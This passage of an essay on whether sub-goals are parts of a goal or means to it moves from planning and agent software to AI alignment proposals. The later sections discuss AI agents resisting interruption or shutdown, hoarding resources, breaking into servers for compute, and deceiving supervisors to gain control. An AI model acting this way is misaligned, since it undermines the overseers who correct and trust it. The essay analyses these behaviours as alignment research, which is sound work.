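The problem is decidable if every task breaks up only into tasks at a lower level, as when a factory makes components and then assembles them. Mina's trip is like this, because travelling breaks up into renting and driving, which do not break up further. The problem is also decidable if the tasks in every network come in a strict order, so that the planner never interleaves subtasks of different tasks. According to *On the Decidability of HTN Planning with Task Insertion*, it is also decidable if the planner may insert tasks that no method lists.

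The proof about expressive power depends on tasks that can nest without limit, but no real computer has unlimited memory. In practice, the main benefit is probably that programmers can write goals like a round trip more naturally. The proof supports the idea that some goals concern what happens along the way, but it doesn't show that every subtask is part of the task above it.

### Whether subtasks are parts

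Many subtasks prepare for the larger task without being part of it. If a landslide closes the road just after Mina has rented a car, she hasn't completed any of her trip. Erol and colleagues' fuller description of flying to New York mixes preparation with travel, since it includes making reservations, buying a ticket and going to the airport.

In *UMCP*, Erol, Hendler and Nau separate conditions the planner has to bring about from conditions it only has to check. Their example is a method for putting one toy block on top of another. The planner has to clear the tops of both blocks before it moves one, so the subtasks include clearing them as well as the move. It only has to check where the block stood before. This helps to distinguish means from enabling conditions, but it does not distinguish means from parts.

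A method for Mina's trip can therefore involve all four relations:

| Item | Role in the network | Relation to the trip |
|---|---|---|
| Driving to Las Vegas | Subtask | Part |
| Renting a car | Subtask | Means |
| Having a licence | Condition to check | Enabling condition |
| Going by car, not by plane | Choice of method | Specification |

Renting the car is part of pursuing the trip, as buying theatre tickets was for Nadia, but not part of achieving it.

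Treating preparation as part of the journey can also produce a worse plan. When the planner replaces a task with subtasks, anything that had to come before the task now has to come before all of them. The show comes before the journey home, and renting the second car is listed as part of that journey, so Mina cannot rent the car until after the show, even though renting it doesn't require her to wait. A programmer who noticed that the rental was only preparation could list it separately and let her arrange both cars before leaving Washington.

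### Entailment and causal laws

Engineers who design software also break up goals. Axel van Lamsweerde and colleagues developed KAOS, a method for working out what a system has to do, from around 1990. It has formal conditions for when sub-goals G1 to Gn refine a goal G, given domain knowledge D:

- **Completeness:** G1 to Gn, together with D, entail G.
- **Minimality:** if any one of the sub-goals is removed, the rest no longer entail G, even with D.
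- **Consistency:** G1 to Gn and D do not contradict one another.

These are stricter versions of three of Edvardsson Björnberg's requirements for public goals. They make it possible to check a refinement by proof, but either a set of means or a set of parts can satisfy them.

Suppose the goal is for Mina to be in Las Vegas on Friday night. The sub-goals are that she has a ticket for the noon flight and that she is at the gate on time. The domain knowledge is that the airline will carry anyone who meets both conditions to Las Vegas by evening. Together these entail the goal, neither sub-goal is enough alone, and the sub-goals and domain knowledge are consistent with each other. Now suppose the goal is a round trip, with the sub-goals that Mina travels to Las Vegas and that she then travels home. The same three conditions hold, but these sub-goals are parts of the goal, whereas those in the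 flight example are means to it.

Minimality excludes some means. If the sub-goals are renting a car, driving to Las Vegas and driving home, the two drives already entail the round trip, so renting the car is redundant. An engineer would have to list it one level down, under driving. But minimality cannot exclude the ticket, because the ticket is listed instead of the journey it helps to cause.

Another test is whether the entailment depends on causal laws. In the flight example, it depends on the law that the airline will carry Mina to Las Vegas, while the round trip entailment follows from what a round trip is. The test is right in both cases, but it needs some care.

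The question has to be about causal laws, not domain knowledge in general. If Mina wants to visit Nevada, visiting Las Vegas achieves that only because Las Vegas is in Nevada. That geographical fact is domain knowledge, but it is not a causal law, since her visit to Las Vegas does not cause her to visit Nevada.

The test also has to apply to each sub-goal separately. Suppose Mina's sub-goals are travelling to Las Vegas and boarding a coach that will take her home. The proof needs a causal law about the coach, but travelling to Las Vegas is still part of the trip. Moore's distinction between parts and means suggests asking of each sub-goal whether the goal would still require it if the laws of nature were different. If people could move between cities by wishing, Mina would not need a coach or a car, but her round trip would still include being in Las Vegas.

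The test can also miss a causal relation when a sub-goal is both a part and a means. If someone wants to own a house they built themselves, building it is part of the goal by definition, but it also causes the house to exist.

Asking about causal laws therefore helps if engineers record those laws separately from definitions and facts such as geography. The formal conditions do not require this separation, because D can contain all three. The test also would not help Mina decide whether seeing a show is part of the trip she wants, because that is a question about her goal.

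### Two kinds of line in a diagram

The i* notation, which Eric Yu devised in the 1990s, seems more promising because it has different links for means and for decomposition. A means-end link is an arrow from a task to a goal that the task would achieve. A decomposition link is a line with a short bar across it that connects a task to what is needed to carry it out, which can include other tasks, goals and resources.

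In practice the two links mark a different contrast, between alternatives and joint requirements. Several means-end links to one goal usually show alternatives, any one of which is enough. Driving and flying could each have such a link to "Mina gets to Las Vegas", although driving there is a specification of getting there and not a separate cause of it. Decomposition links show things that are all needed for a task, which could include the car. In the notation from the quartet example, means-end links behave like a maximum and decomposition links like a minimum. A later version of the language, iStar 2.0, makes this explicit by replacing both with refinement links marked "or" and "and".

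*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yijun Yu, 2026) uses i* to design AI agents, meaning programs that use a language model to choose and run software tools. Its diagrams describe how engineers organise the program, not goals that the model may have learned. The goal "Execute Tool" breaks up into parsing the request, validating its parameters, executing the action and returning the result. All four subtasks are needed, but validation is preparation, as renting the car was for Mina. If the program crashes just after validating the parameters, it has not executed any of the action.

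Validation also serves other goals. Yijun Yu gives it a strong positive link to security and safety, and gives executing the action a negative link to security and cost. The method is to find tasks that serve a functional goal, through either a means-end or a decomposition link, and also affect a quality such as security. When many tasks affect the same quality, engineers can handle it in one place instead of scattering checks through the program. To do this, they don't need to know which tasks are parts of the functional goal and which are means to it.

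Anyone judging whether an agent had achieved its goals would need to know which subgoals were part of a goal and which were only means to it. Yijun Yu breaks up "Cost Efficiency" into controlling the use of tokens (the units of text that models process), sending alerts about anomalies and enabling cost reports. An agent could send every alert and report on time and still waste money. Controlling the use of tokens comes closer to being part of cost efficiency, whereas alerts and reports only help people to achieve it.

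### When a software agent should drop a sub-goal

Many software agents follow the belief-desire-intention model, in which a program tracks the agent's beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to. Some of these programs store only procedures for pursuing a goal, so they cannot detect when the agent has achieved it by luck. In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues give each goal a success condition, a set of plans and a failure condition. The agent keeps the goal until either condition becomes true.

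Their example is a hungry cat that plans to jump onto a chair and from there to a table with food on it. Someone moves the chair, so the cat goes by way of a shelf, finds food there and eats it. The cat had no reason to give up the goal of reaching food when its first plan failed, and no reason to go on to the table once it had food. If someone had moved the food instead of the chair, the cat could have completed its plan without reaching its goal.

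These rules work badly if the success condition describes only the end of a round trip. With "Mina is in Washington" as the condition, the goal succeeds at once and the agent does nothing.

Sardina and Padgham, in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, consider goals that an agent has only for the sake of other goals. An agent wants to quench her thirst and goes to a shop to buy a can of soda. The soda has sold out, but the shop has bottled water. If she is programmed in AgentSpeak, an older language, she might give up on quenching her thirst. In earlier versions of Sardina and Padgham's own language, she might wait indefinitely for more soda. In their revised language, she drops the goal of buying soda and buys water.

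They prove that an agent in this language drops a goal with a success condition only in certain circumstances:

- She has achieved the goal, or its failure condition is true.
- She has achieved a higher goal that it served, or that goal has failed.
- She cannot act on the goal at present, but she has another way of pursuing a higher goal.
- It belongs to a higher goal that she has to plan in advance, and no plan for that goal works.

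The agent looks for alternatives at the lowest level first. If she had a plan for using a vending machine, she would try that before giving up on soda. If she could find neither soda nor another drink, she would wait.

Suppose a friend gives her a glass of water on the way to the shop, and it quenches her thirst. She no longer has a reason to buy soda, so she drops that goal under the rule about achieved higher goals. If the success condition describes the whole round trip, the same rule cannot make Mina's agent drop the journey home while she is still in Las Vegas, because only coming home would complete the trip. If she stops wanting to make the trip at all, she no longer has a reason for the car or any remaining journeys.

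The rule about alternatives is riskier. Suppose the show has sold out and the software has another stored plan for visiting Las Vegas, without a show. The agent might switch to that plan and record a success. That is fine if the show was just one way to spend the evening. But if seeing it was part of the trip Mina wanted, she has achieved only some of her goal or settled for a different one. The agent can distinguish these cases only if the success condition includes seeing the show.

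### Agents with ranked goals

An agent may also have to set a goal aside because it conflicts with something more important. Khan and Lespérance (2010), in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, describe an agent who wants always to be rich, to get a PhD at some time and always to be happy, in that order of priority. She knows that getting a PhD is incompatible with being rich and also with being happy. The software starts with the top goal and goes down the list, making each goal active if it is possible along with the active goals above it. This amounts to a lexical ranking. The results change when she goes bankrupt:

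| Goal, in order of priority | Before bankruptcy | After bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Always be rich | Active | Inactive, because impossible |
| Get a PhD | Inactive | Active |
| Always be happy | Active | Inactive |

The software keeps inactive goals in case they become possible again, so the agent can return to the PhD. But she stops pursuing happiness even though it is still possible. Khan and Lespérance acknowledge that these goals are less persistent than intentions in Michael Bratman's theory of practical reasoning, in which people do not reconsider everything at each step.

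*Prioritized Goals and Subgoals in a Logical Account of Goal Change*, an earlier paper by Khan and Lespérance, adds sub-goals. The agent decides to work hard in order to be rich, and to be energetic in order to work hard. The software stores each sub-goal together with the goals above it, so the new entries are "be rich and work hard" and "be rich, work hard and be energetic". When the agent drops a goal, the software erases every entry that implies it. Dropping the goal of working hard therefore removes both new entries but leaves the original goal of being rich, while dropping the goal of being rich removes all three.

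New entries go to the bottom of the list, so "be rich and work hard" ranks below being happy. If hard work would make the agent unhappy, she will stay happy and not work hard, even though being rich matters more to her. This is reasonable if she could get rich in another way. If she knew that hard work was the only way, being happy would conflict with being rich, and the goal of being happy would become inactive instead.

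The logic treats parts differently because it represents a goal by all the courses of events that would satisfy it. Mina travels home in every course of events in which she makes a round trip. An agent with the goal of a round trip therefore already has the goal of travelling home, and cannot adopt it as a sub-goal. If the agent drops the goal of travelling home, the software also erases the goal of the round trip. By contrast, the agent in the example can stop working hard and still want to be rich.

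Dropping some means would have the same effect. If the axioms describing the world made driving the only way out of Las Vegas, dropping the drive home would also erase the round trip. This is sensible, because Mina could not get home without driving. If Las Vegas then opened an airport and the programmer changed the axioms, Mina's agent could drop the drive and keep the round trip, but it still could not drop the journey home and keep the round trip.

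## Proposals for AI agents: the chef's cake and the mathematician's practice

A programmer wrote the rules for when Mina's agent drops a sub-goal. AI agents built on language models get their goals mostly from training and from instructions in ordinary language, so nobody can look up which sub-goals they would drop. Many researchers worry that a capable agent would hoard resources or resist being switched off, because more resources and time help with almost any goal. Some have therefore asked whether agents should have a different kind of goal.

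Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, recommend giving AI agents goals like those people hold only as means. They start with someone who wants to bake a chocolate cake and cares about nothing else. This person would not mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. But if they first have to buy cocoa powder, they must be careful with the oven, the eggs and the milk while getting it, because the cake still needs them. The goal of buying cocoa therefore comes with unstated limits on what the person may damage in pursuing it.

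Suppose a chef cares only about a restaurant's long-term success, and bakes a cake because a customer has ordered one. The chef doesn't know what people will order tomorrow, so it makes sense not to waste ingredients or ruin tools. Other chefs are cooking too, so the chef puts the eggs back where they will look for them, or tells them where the eggs are. Clean plates, counter space and money help with nearly every dish. A chef who wanted only this cake might grab them all at the start, but this chef leaves them free for the others and wipes down a counter when there is time.

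Wentworth and Lorell think this sounds like corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. They suggest leaving out the top-level goal. The AI would have only instrumental goals, like buying cocoa, and would try not to interfere with anything useful for a wide range of goals, whoever holds them. They offer this as a research direction and suggest training a system to work with many copies of itself to see what happens.

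### If the cake is part of the meal

Suppose a family has booked a birthday dinner of soup, fish and cake, and the chef's goal is to serve that dinner. The cake is now part of the goal rather than a means to it. The chef still has good reason to leave bowls for the soup and room in the oven for the fish, just as Kenny had reason to leave flour for his cake. So the chef's restraint depends on the cake sharing a higher-order goal with other things that need the same equipment, not on the cake being a means. One commenter on the post explained the original example similarly, saying that a higher goal usually produces several sub-goals, none of them important enough to override the rest.

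A chef may also show no restraint when the cake is only a means. If the chef only wants to get through tonight and the cake is the last order, the chef has no further use for the oven and no reason to keep it from melting.

Whether the cake is a part or a means makes a difference when someone wants the chef to stop baking.

| What happens | Cake as a means to pleasing the family | Cake as part of the dinner |
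|---|---|---|
| Other dishes need plates | Leave some plates | Leave some plates |
| Free wine would please the family just as much | Stop baking | Keep baking |
| The family cancels | Stop baking | Stop baking |

In the second row, a chef who sees the cake as a means loses nothing by handing over the oven, but one who sees it as part of the dinner has a reason to argue, because the dinner would be incomplete without it. In this respect Wentworth and Lorell are right that goals held as means are friendlier. An AI that treats finishing each task as part of its goal has a reason to resist interruption that it would lack if it saw the task as replaceable.

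But even when a lower-order goal is only a means, how easily an agent can be told to drop it depends on the higher-order goal. If the manager says "stop" and the chef is sure that finishing the cake would help the restaurant more, the chef has a reason to carry on. An AI in that position would be corrigible only if doing what people ask mattered to its higher-order goal.

### Whose toes

One commenter pointed out that the chefs all want the same thing. Two agents who know they share an end will normally coordinate and keep each other informed, whether they see their tasks as means to that end or as parts of it. Wentworth and Lorell accept that the chef might happily ruin the day of a taxi driver in another city. To protect the taxi driver, they rely on the idea that the same few things are useful for almost everyone's goals, so an agent who leaves those things alone will rarely interfere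 with anyone.

One commenter predicted that an agent built like this would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, because these are useful for nearly every goal. A defender of the post replied that the agent would do so only if this didn't interfere with other sub-goals, and that others could then use the batteries. This reply helps only if the things people need are useful for most goals, and some are not. People need breathable air for nearly everything they do, but machines can do without it. Another commenter noted that a chef's care for the kitchen does little to keep it liveable for cockroaches.

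A story about a camping trip illustrates the same difficulty. In the middle of the night, someone played loud dance music through a speaker in the woods. Most of the group thought it was harmless because there was nobody around for hundreds of metres, but one of them was upset on behalf of the squirrels and pigeons asleep in the trees. They disagreed about whose sub-goals counted, and "don't step on anyone's toes" could not settle that. This seems the most serious of the objections, because it means somebody has to put concern for people into the AI after all.

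Other objections concern agents who do count one another:

- A head chef who closes the restaurant to put in more seats serves its long-term success, but for months none of the other chefs can cook.
- Being predictable and leaving resources within reach is unwise around enemies, who will use both against you. The friendly reasoning therefore breaks down in policing and war.
- An agent with a decisive advantage over everyone else no longer has to treat their goals as limits on its own.
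- An agent that must never make anything harder for anyone might end up doing nothing. A corrigible agent avoids this by checking with the person it works for, but an agent with no goal at the top may not work for anyone.

If an agent has only means, it is unclear what it pursues them for. One commenter drew goals as points, with arrows from each goal to the goals it serves. If no goal is final, no path can end, so in any finite diagram some of the arrows must form a circle. For example, a video game player kills monsters to gain experience and gains experience to kill monsters, though a human player usually also enjoys the game. Aristotle thought that if we chose everything for the sake of something else, our desire would be empty. A circle seems less empty if each step is also worth taking for its own sake.

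### Doing mathematics mathematically

Peli Grietzer (2026), in The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, describes circles of this better kind. Grietzer argues that rational people fit their actions to practices, such as mathematics, friendship and art, instead of having goals, and that rational AIs shouldn't have goals either. A practice includes actions, habits, resources and standards for judging actions. In a healthy practice, actions that meet the standards reliably lead to more actions that meet them. Grietzer's formula is "promote x x-ingly", as when mathematicians promote mathematics by doing good mathematics or honest people promote honesty honestly.

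The mathematical example comes from Terence Tao's writing on what makes mathematics good. Tao lists many qualities, including elegance, clarity and strong results. But he thinks the best work also belongs to a larger story, because it builds on earlier achievements and encourages later ones. He also notices that work good in one of these ways tends to produce work that is good in the others.

An elegant proof therefore serves mathematics in both of the ways that one goal can serve another. It is part of good mathematics, and Grietzer compares an action in a practice to a note in a melody. It also helps cause more good mathematics. Keeney would treat this causal link as a warning of double counting. Grietzer argues that when the things we value keep producing one another, that is evidence that we are valuing something real. People who think only about outcomes, Grietzer says, tend to go further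 than Keeney and mistakenly conclude that they never valued the whole for itself. Physicists who defend quantum theory by pointing to the technology it made possible don't mean that technology is all it is good for.

Keeney and Grietzer can both be right because they answer different questions. Grietzer asks what is worth valuing. Someone who has answered that can still count the applications of physics twice when adding up points for physics and for its applications.

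### How far a practice differs from a goal

Grietzer uses "goal" to mean an outcome that an agent can value separately from the actions leading to it. A round trip, a concert and an entertaining evening are not goals in this sense, because much of what people want from them is what they do along the way. In the wider sense of the word, doing good mathematics is a goal, and each good proof achieves some of it. Grietzer allows that someone could describe a mathematician with this goal as maximising a quantity, though the quantity would look unnatural.

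Still, a practice, unlike a concert, has no endpoint, and its standards change as people work. Tao thinks mathematicians should keep debating what counts as good work in their field. In the notation from the quartet example, new c's keep appearing and practitioners revise f as they work.

The more important difference is that someone with an ordinary goal can use any means that works, while someone who promotes mathematics mathematically uses only means that are also part of the goal. This rules out threatening a rival or bribing an editor, which might lead to more theorems but isn't good mathematics. Grietzer cites an argument by the philosopher Liam Kofi Bright that scientists who cared only about spreading the truth would sometimes commit fraud to do so. Science works better when scientists try to influence it by doing good science.

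This depends on good work usually being the mathematical action that best brings about more good work. Grietzer admits that it isn't always. If a billionaire promised to give mathematics $100 billion in return for the mathematician Jacob Lurie doing some long division by hand, the long division would do far more for mathematics than any proof.

### Transparency as a practice

Grietzer wants AI systems to treat honesty, kindness, transparency and corrigibility in the same way. Corrigibility can defeat itself as a goal, because an AI that wanted to behave corrigibly as much as possible over its lifetime might seize power to stop people from making it less corrigible. Simple rules such as "never lie" can also fail, because a clever system may find ways round them.

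Grietzer's alternative scores each action a for some quality x, such as transparency, and adds two amounts:

value of a = B(x-ness of a) + S(expected x-ness of the agent's later actions, given a)

B and S both have upper limits, and S's is lower. Suppose, for illustration, that B can reach 10 and S can reach 3, and that an AI has to choose how to explain its work to the people supervising it.

| Action | B: transparency now | S: transparency later | Total |
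|---|---|---|---|
| Explain every step | 10 | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Explain most steps, and spend the time saved on a log that makes later work easy to check | 9 | 2.5 | 11.5 |
| Trick the supervisors into giving it control of the log for good | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The AI gives up a little transparency now for a lot later, but it won't deceive anyone for the sake of transparency, even if that would guarantee a thousand years of perfect openness. Later transparency can make up for a small loss now, so this is not a lexical ranking. It is closer to the fire chiefs' policy of accepting small risks to save property and refusing large ones. As with that policy, someone has to set the limits, and if S could go high enough, a large deception could be worth it again.

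### The bus to the office

A harder problem is deciding which actions belong to the practice. Grietzer gives the examples of a mathematician who picks up a pen, takes a bus to the office and perhaps buys amphetamines, and an AI mathematician that opens a programming tool, searches for papers and perhaps "harvests Earth for compute". Grietzer says that the questions are complex.

They are awkward because mathematics needs means that are not parts of it. The bus ride helps the mathematician prove theorems, but it isn't good mathematics. An agent limited to means that are also parts of the practice could not take the bus. If it may use other means as well, something besides the practice has to rule out harvesting the Earth.

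Grietzer answers that looking after a practice is itself a practice. Coaches, fundraisers and couples' therapists each have standards for how to help without taking over. But Grietzer points out that an AI therapist on Mars might look after a couple's marriage well and still strip the Earth for computing power to do it better. To rule that out, Grietzer adds kindness, honesty and the other virtues, which apply to everything an agent does.

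At that point, most of the protection comes from the virtues and little from the structure of mathematics. That may be fine, but designers still face the old problem of making sure an AI has the right idea of kindness. Grietzer thinks this will be easier than it sounds, because kind acts tend to spread kindness, and habits that reinforce themselves should survive training. But cruelty can spread too, and Grietzer allows that some bad practices promote themselves, so an AI cannot judge whether a practice is good by whether it lasts.

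### Needing resources

An AI mathematician needs electricity whatever its practice. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) uses Aristotle to explain why AI systems might pursue things like electricity without anybody asking them to. For Aristotle, the only end a bed has as a bed is the one people give it, which is to be slept on. To serve that end, it has to be stable and roughly flat. Aristotle calls this hypothetical necessity, because the bed needs these features only if people are to sleep on it.

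Fourie treats AI systems as artefacts whose ends come from designers, trainers and users. These ends can combine in ways that nobody planned. If training rewards a system for planning far ahead, and people then use it where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire resources to do its job. Other unplanned behaviour is more like an accident, as in Aristotle's example of a man who goes to the market for another reason and happens to meet someone who owes him money.

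Fourie concludes that some pursuit of instrumental goals is "constitutive of complex goal-directed artefacts", so people should manage it rather than try to eliminate it. "Constitutive" has a different sense here than it does for putting and golf. Fourie claims that seeking means is part of being a system that pursues goals. It doesn't follow that the means are part of the goal, just as shopping isn't part of a cake even though every baker has to shop.

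The conclusion also goes further than the argument. A house needs walls of some kind, but they need not be brick. Likewise, an AI that needs more computing power may find it useful to take it but doesn't have to, since it could often ask for it, wait its turn or manage with less. An enabling condition, such as the air in the concert hall, becomes a sub-goal only when the agent has to do something about it, so an AI with a secure power supply has less reason to seek one. Even if a system that pursues goals must have some instrumental goals, people may therefore be able to remove the particular ones that worry them. Fourie's own advice includes making systems plan less far ahead, which would reduce their need for extra resources and for self-preservation.

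### Strategies that harden

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals is deep. He suggests that people start with some early values and develop strategies for achieving them, and that these strategies then become fixed and lead to further strategies. He compares this with evolution. The genes for chlorophyll came early, and so many later genes depend on them that they are now hard to replace. They might therefore be mistaken for the genes that a plant's other genes exist to pass on. Ngo would likewise describe goals by which have power over which, and which are easiest to replace.

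Hardening is the change that Mill described in people who come to love money. Ngo also describes a different change, in which children start with underspecified values and fill them in as they grow up. Suppose a girl wants people to like her, and learns to tell jokes. Her joke-telling might harden, so that she goes on polishing her act even if she loses all her friends. Or she might specify her goal by deciding that being good company, for her, means making people laugh. Then an act that drove everyone away would fail by her own standard. Unlike a hardened strategy, this specification can't compete with the original goal, because it is a version of that goal.

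With AI agents, strategies that harden into goals are the greater worry. An agent that gathered computing power in training because it helped with tasks might keep gathering it when it has no tasks left. But strategies don't always harden. Many people work for forty years at jobs they never come to love. Asking whether someone would stop an activity if it no longer helped is still a good test, as it was for Leila's running, even if the answer changes over the years.

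### Goals that change with the context

An agent's goals might also differ from one task to the next. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue, two AI researchers discuss whether that could last. They distinguish a system that pursues one fixed goal in every context from a system whose goal, if it has one, depends on the context. One of them, Matt, thinks a highly capable AI could be context-dependent, and that a fixed goal is much more obviously dangerous. The other thinks a highly capable AI would have stable long-term goals, because goals that vary with context would not survive reflection.

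Their main example is an AI that can carry out a six-month research project. Matt imagines this AI as one that could break into a server to get more processors but sees no reason to. Nobody has given it a rule against this. It has learned to combine the methods that human researchers use, and breaking into servers isn't one of them. The other researcher replies that research constantly involves noticing that you lack something and finding a way to get it. Any really new project would include more than ten steps further from the AI's training than looking for spare processors. If the AI can manage those steps, it will probably look for processors too.

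They don't discuss reflection directly, but one of their examples is close to it. Suppose trainers reward an AI for working in the style of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Matt thinks this would change which ideas occur to the AI without giving it the goal of resembling Schmidhuber. The other researcher thinks that after six months the AI might notice that it rarely has certain kinds of ideas, see this as a weakness and try to correct it. If working in that style were one of its goals, it would keep the style even after finding that it slowed the research.

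This suggests that goals that vary with context could be stable if they were specifications of one higher-order goal. For example, an assistant might aim to be brief when someone wants a summary and thorough when someone wants a contract checked, and both aims can be specifications of giving people the help they need. An assistant that reflected on the difference would find a good reason for it and no reason to become equally brief everywhere.

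The same idea applies to the processors. If the AI's goal is to do the project honestly with the resources people have given it, breaking into a server would spoil the achievement, as bribery would spoil Grietzer's mathematics. But if its goal is just to get the result, not thinking of the server is only a habit, and an AI looking for its own weaknesses would have a reason to change it.

However, Matt considers an agent more dangerous if it has one higher-order goal in every context. Specification would make the agent's varied behaviour stable, but that behaviour would be safe only if the higher-order goal were good.

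Researchers can also easily invent a higher-order goal after the fact. Any set of habits could count as specifications of "do whatever training rewarded in this situation", just as anything a person wants can count as part of their happiness if Mill's claim is empty. To look for a real higher-order goal, researchers could test the assistant in situations that none of its habits fit, such as explaining a serious diagnosis to a frightened child, who needs something other than a short summary or a thorough report. If the assistant works out what would help the child, that is some evidence that helping people was the goal behind both habits.

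A commenter on the dialogue hoped for an AI that reflects enough to be useful but never re-examines its values, and compared it to an accountant who works for the Nazis and thinks only about accounting. The reply was that hard problems sometimes require people to rethink their whole strategy, so useful reflection is hard to separate from dangerous reflection. The accountant is also a discouraging model for safety because his fault was failing to reflect.

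### Whether an AI could be wise

If an AI can work out what would count as helping someone, it is reasoning about more than means. That matters for an argument that AI can never be wise. The philosopher Cheng-hung Tsai, who rejects its conclusion, sets it out roughly like this:

1. An agent is genuinely wise only if it can deliberate about the final goal of the domain it is in.
2. An intelligent agent cannot deliberate about that goal.
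3. So an intelligent agent cannot be genuinely wise.
4. An artificial wisdom system is, at its core, an intelligent agent.
5. So an artificial wisdom system cannot be genuinely wise.

Step 2 relies on the idea that intelligence finds means to goals, while wisdom also judges the goals. Stichter used a similar contrast when he denied that expert firefighters need wisdom. Tsai and Swartwood both hold that human wisdom is an expert skill. In *Wisdom*, Tsai considers this contrast as an objection to their view and answers that experts can and should deliberate about the ends they pursue.

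An AI might do the same when giving medical advice. *Practical wisdom in medicine* discusses the suggestion that the ends of medicine include preventing suffering and promoting well-being, and that doctors have to specify these broad ends for each patient. Suppose an AI is advising a pianist with cancer. One drug offers her a better chance of living another ten years but will probably numb her fingers. The AI can look up the odds, but it also has to work out what well-being would consist in for her. If it asks how she feels about giving up the piano, and changes its advice when she says she would rather teach than perform anyway, it is reasoning about an end, and in that sense step 2 is false.

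Someone could object that step 1 requires more than this, because the AI has worked out what the pianist's well-being consists in without asking whether to care about it. A burglar's assistant could work out what a satisfying burglary consists in just as skilfully. This objection is strong for narrow domains such as medicine or burglary, where a wise agent should be able to ask whether the goal is worth pursuing and how it fits with everything else. It is weaker if the domain is life as a whole. Hardly anyone deliberates about whether to live well, so deliberating about that goal is mostly deliberating about what living well consists in.

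It is also doubtful whether the AI has such a goal of its own. Tsai reports a common view among philosophers and psychologists that a person is wise if and only if they know how to live well. The AI in the example is specifying the pianist's end, and it could be an excellent adviser without having a life that could go well or badly. But people also call someone wise for the advice they give others, and the argument does not rule out an AI being wise in that way.

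Psychologists who study wisdom have asked people what a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away should consider and do. People who just call the idea crazy score lower than those who say that marriage at 15 is usually a bad idea but ask whether she is terminally ill, has just lost her parents or lives in a culture with different values. Language models can easily produce the higher-scoring kind of answer, perhaps because their training data contains many like it. A better test would be to add a detail, such as living parents who are pressing her to marry, and see whether the advice changes in a way that makes sense for her.
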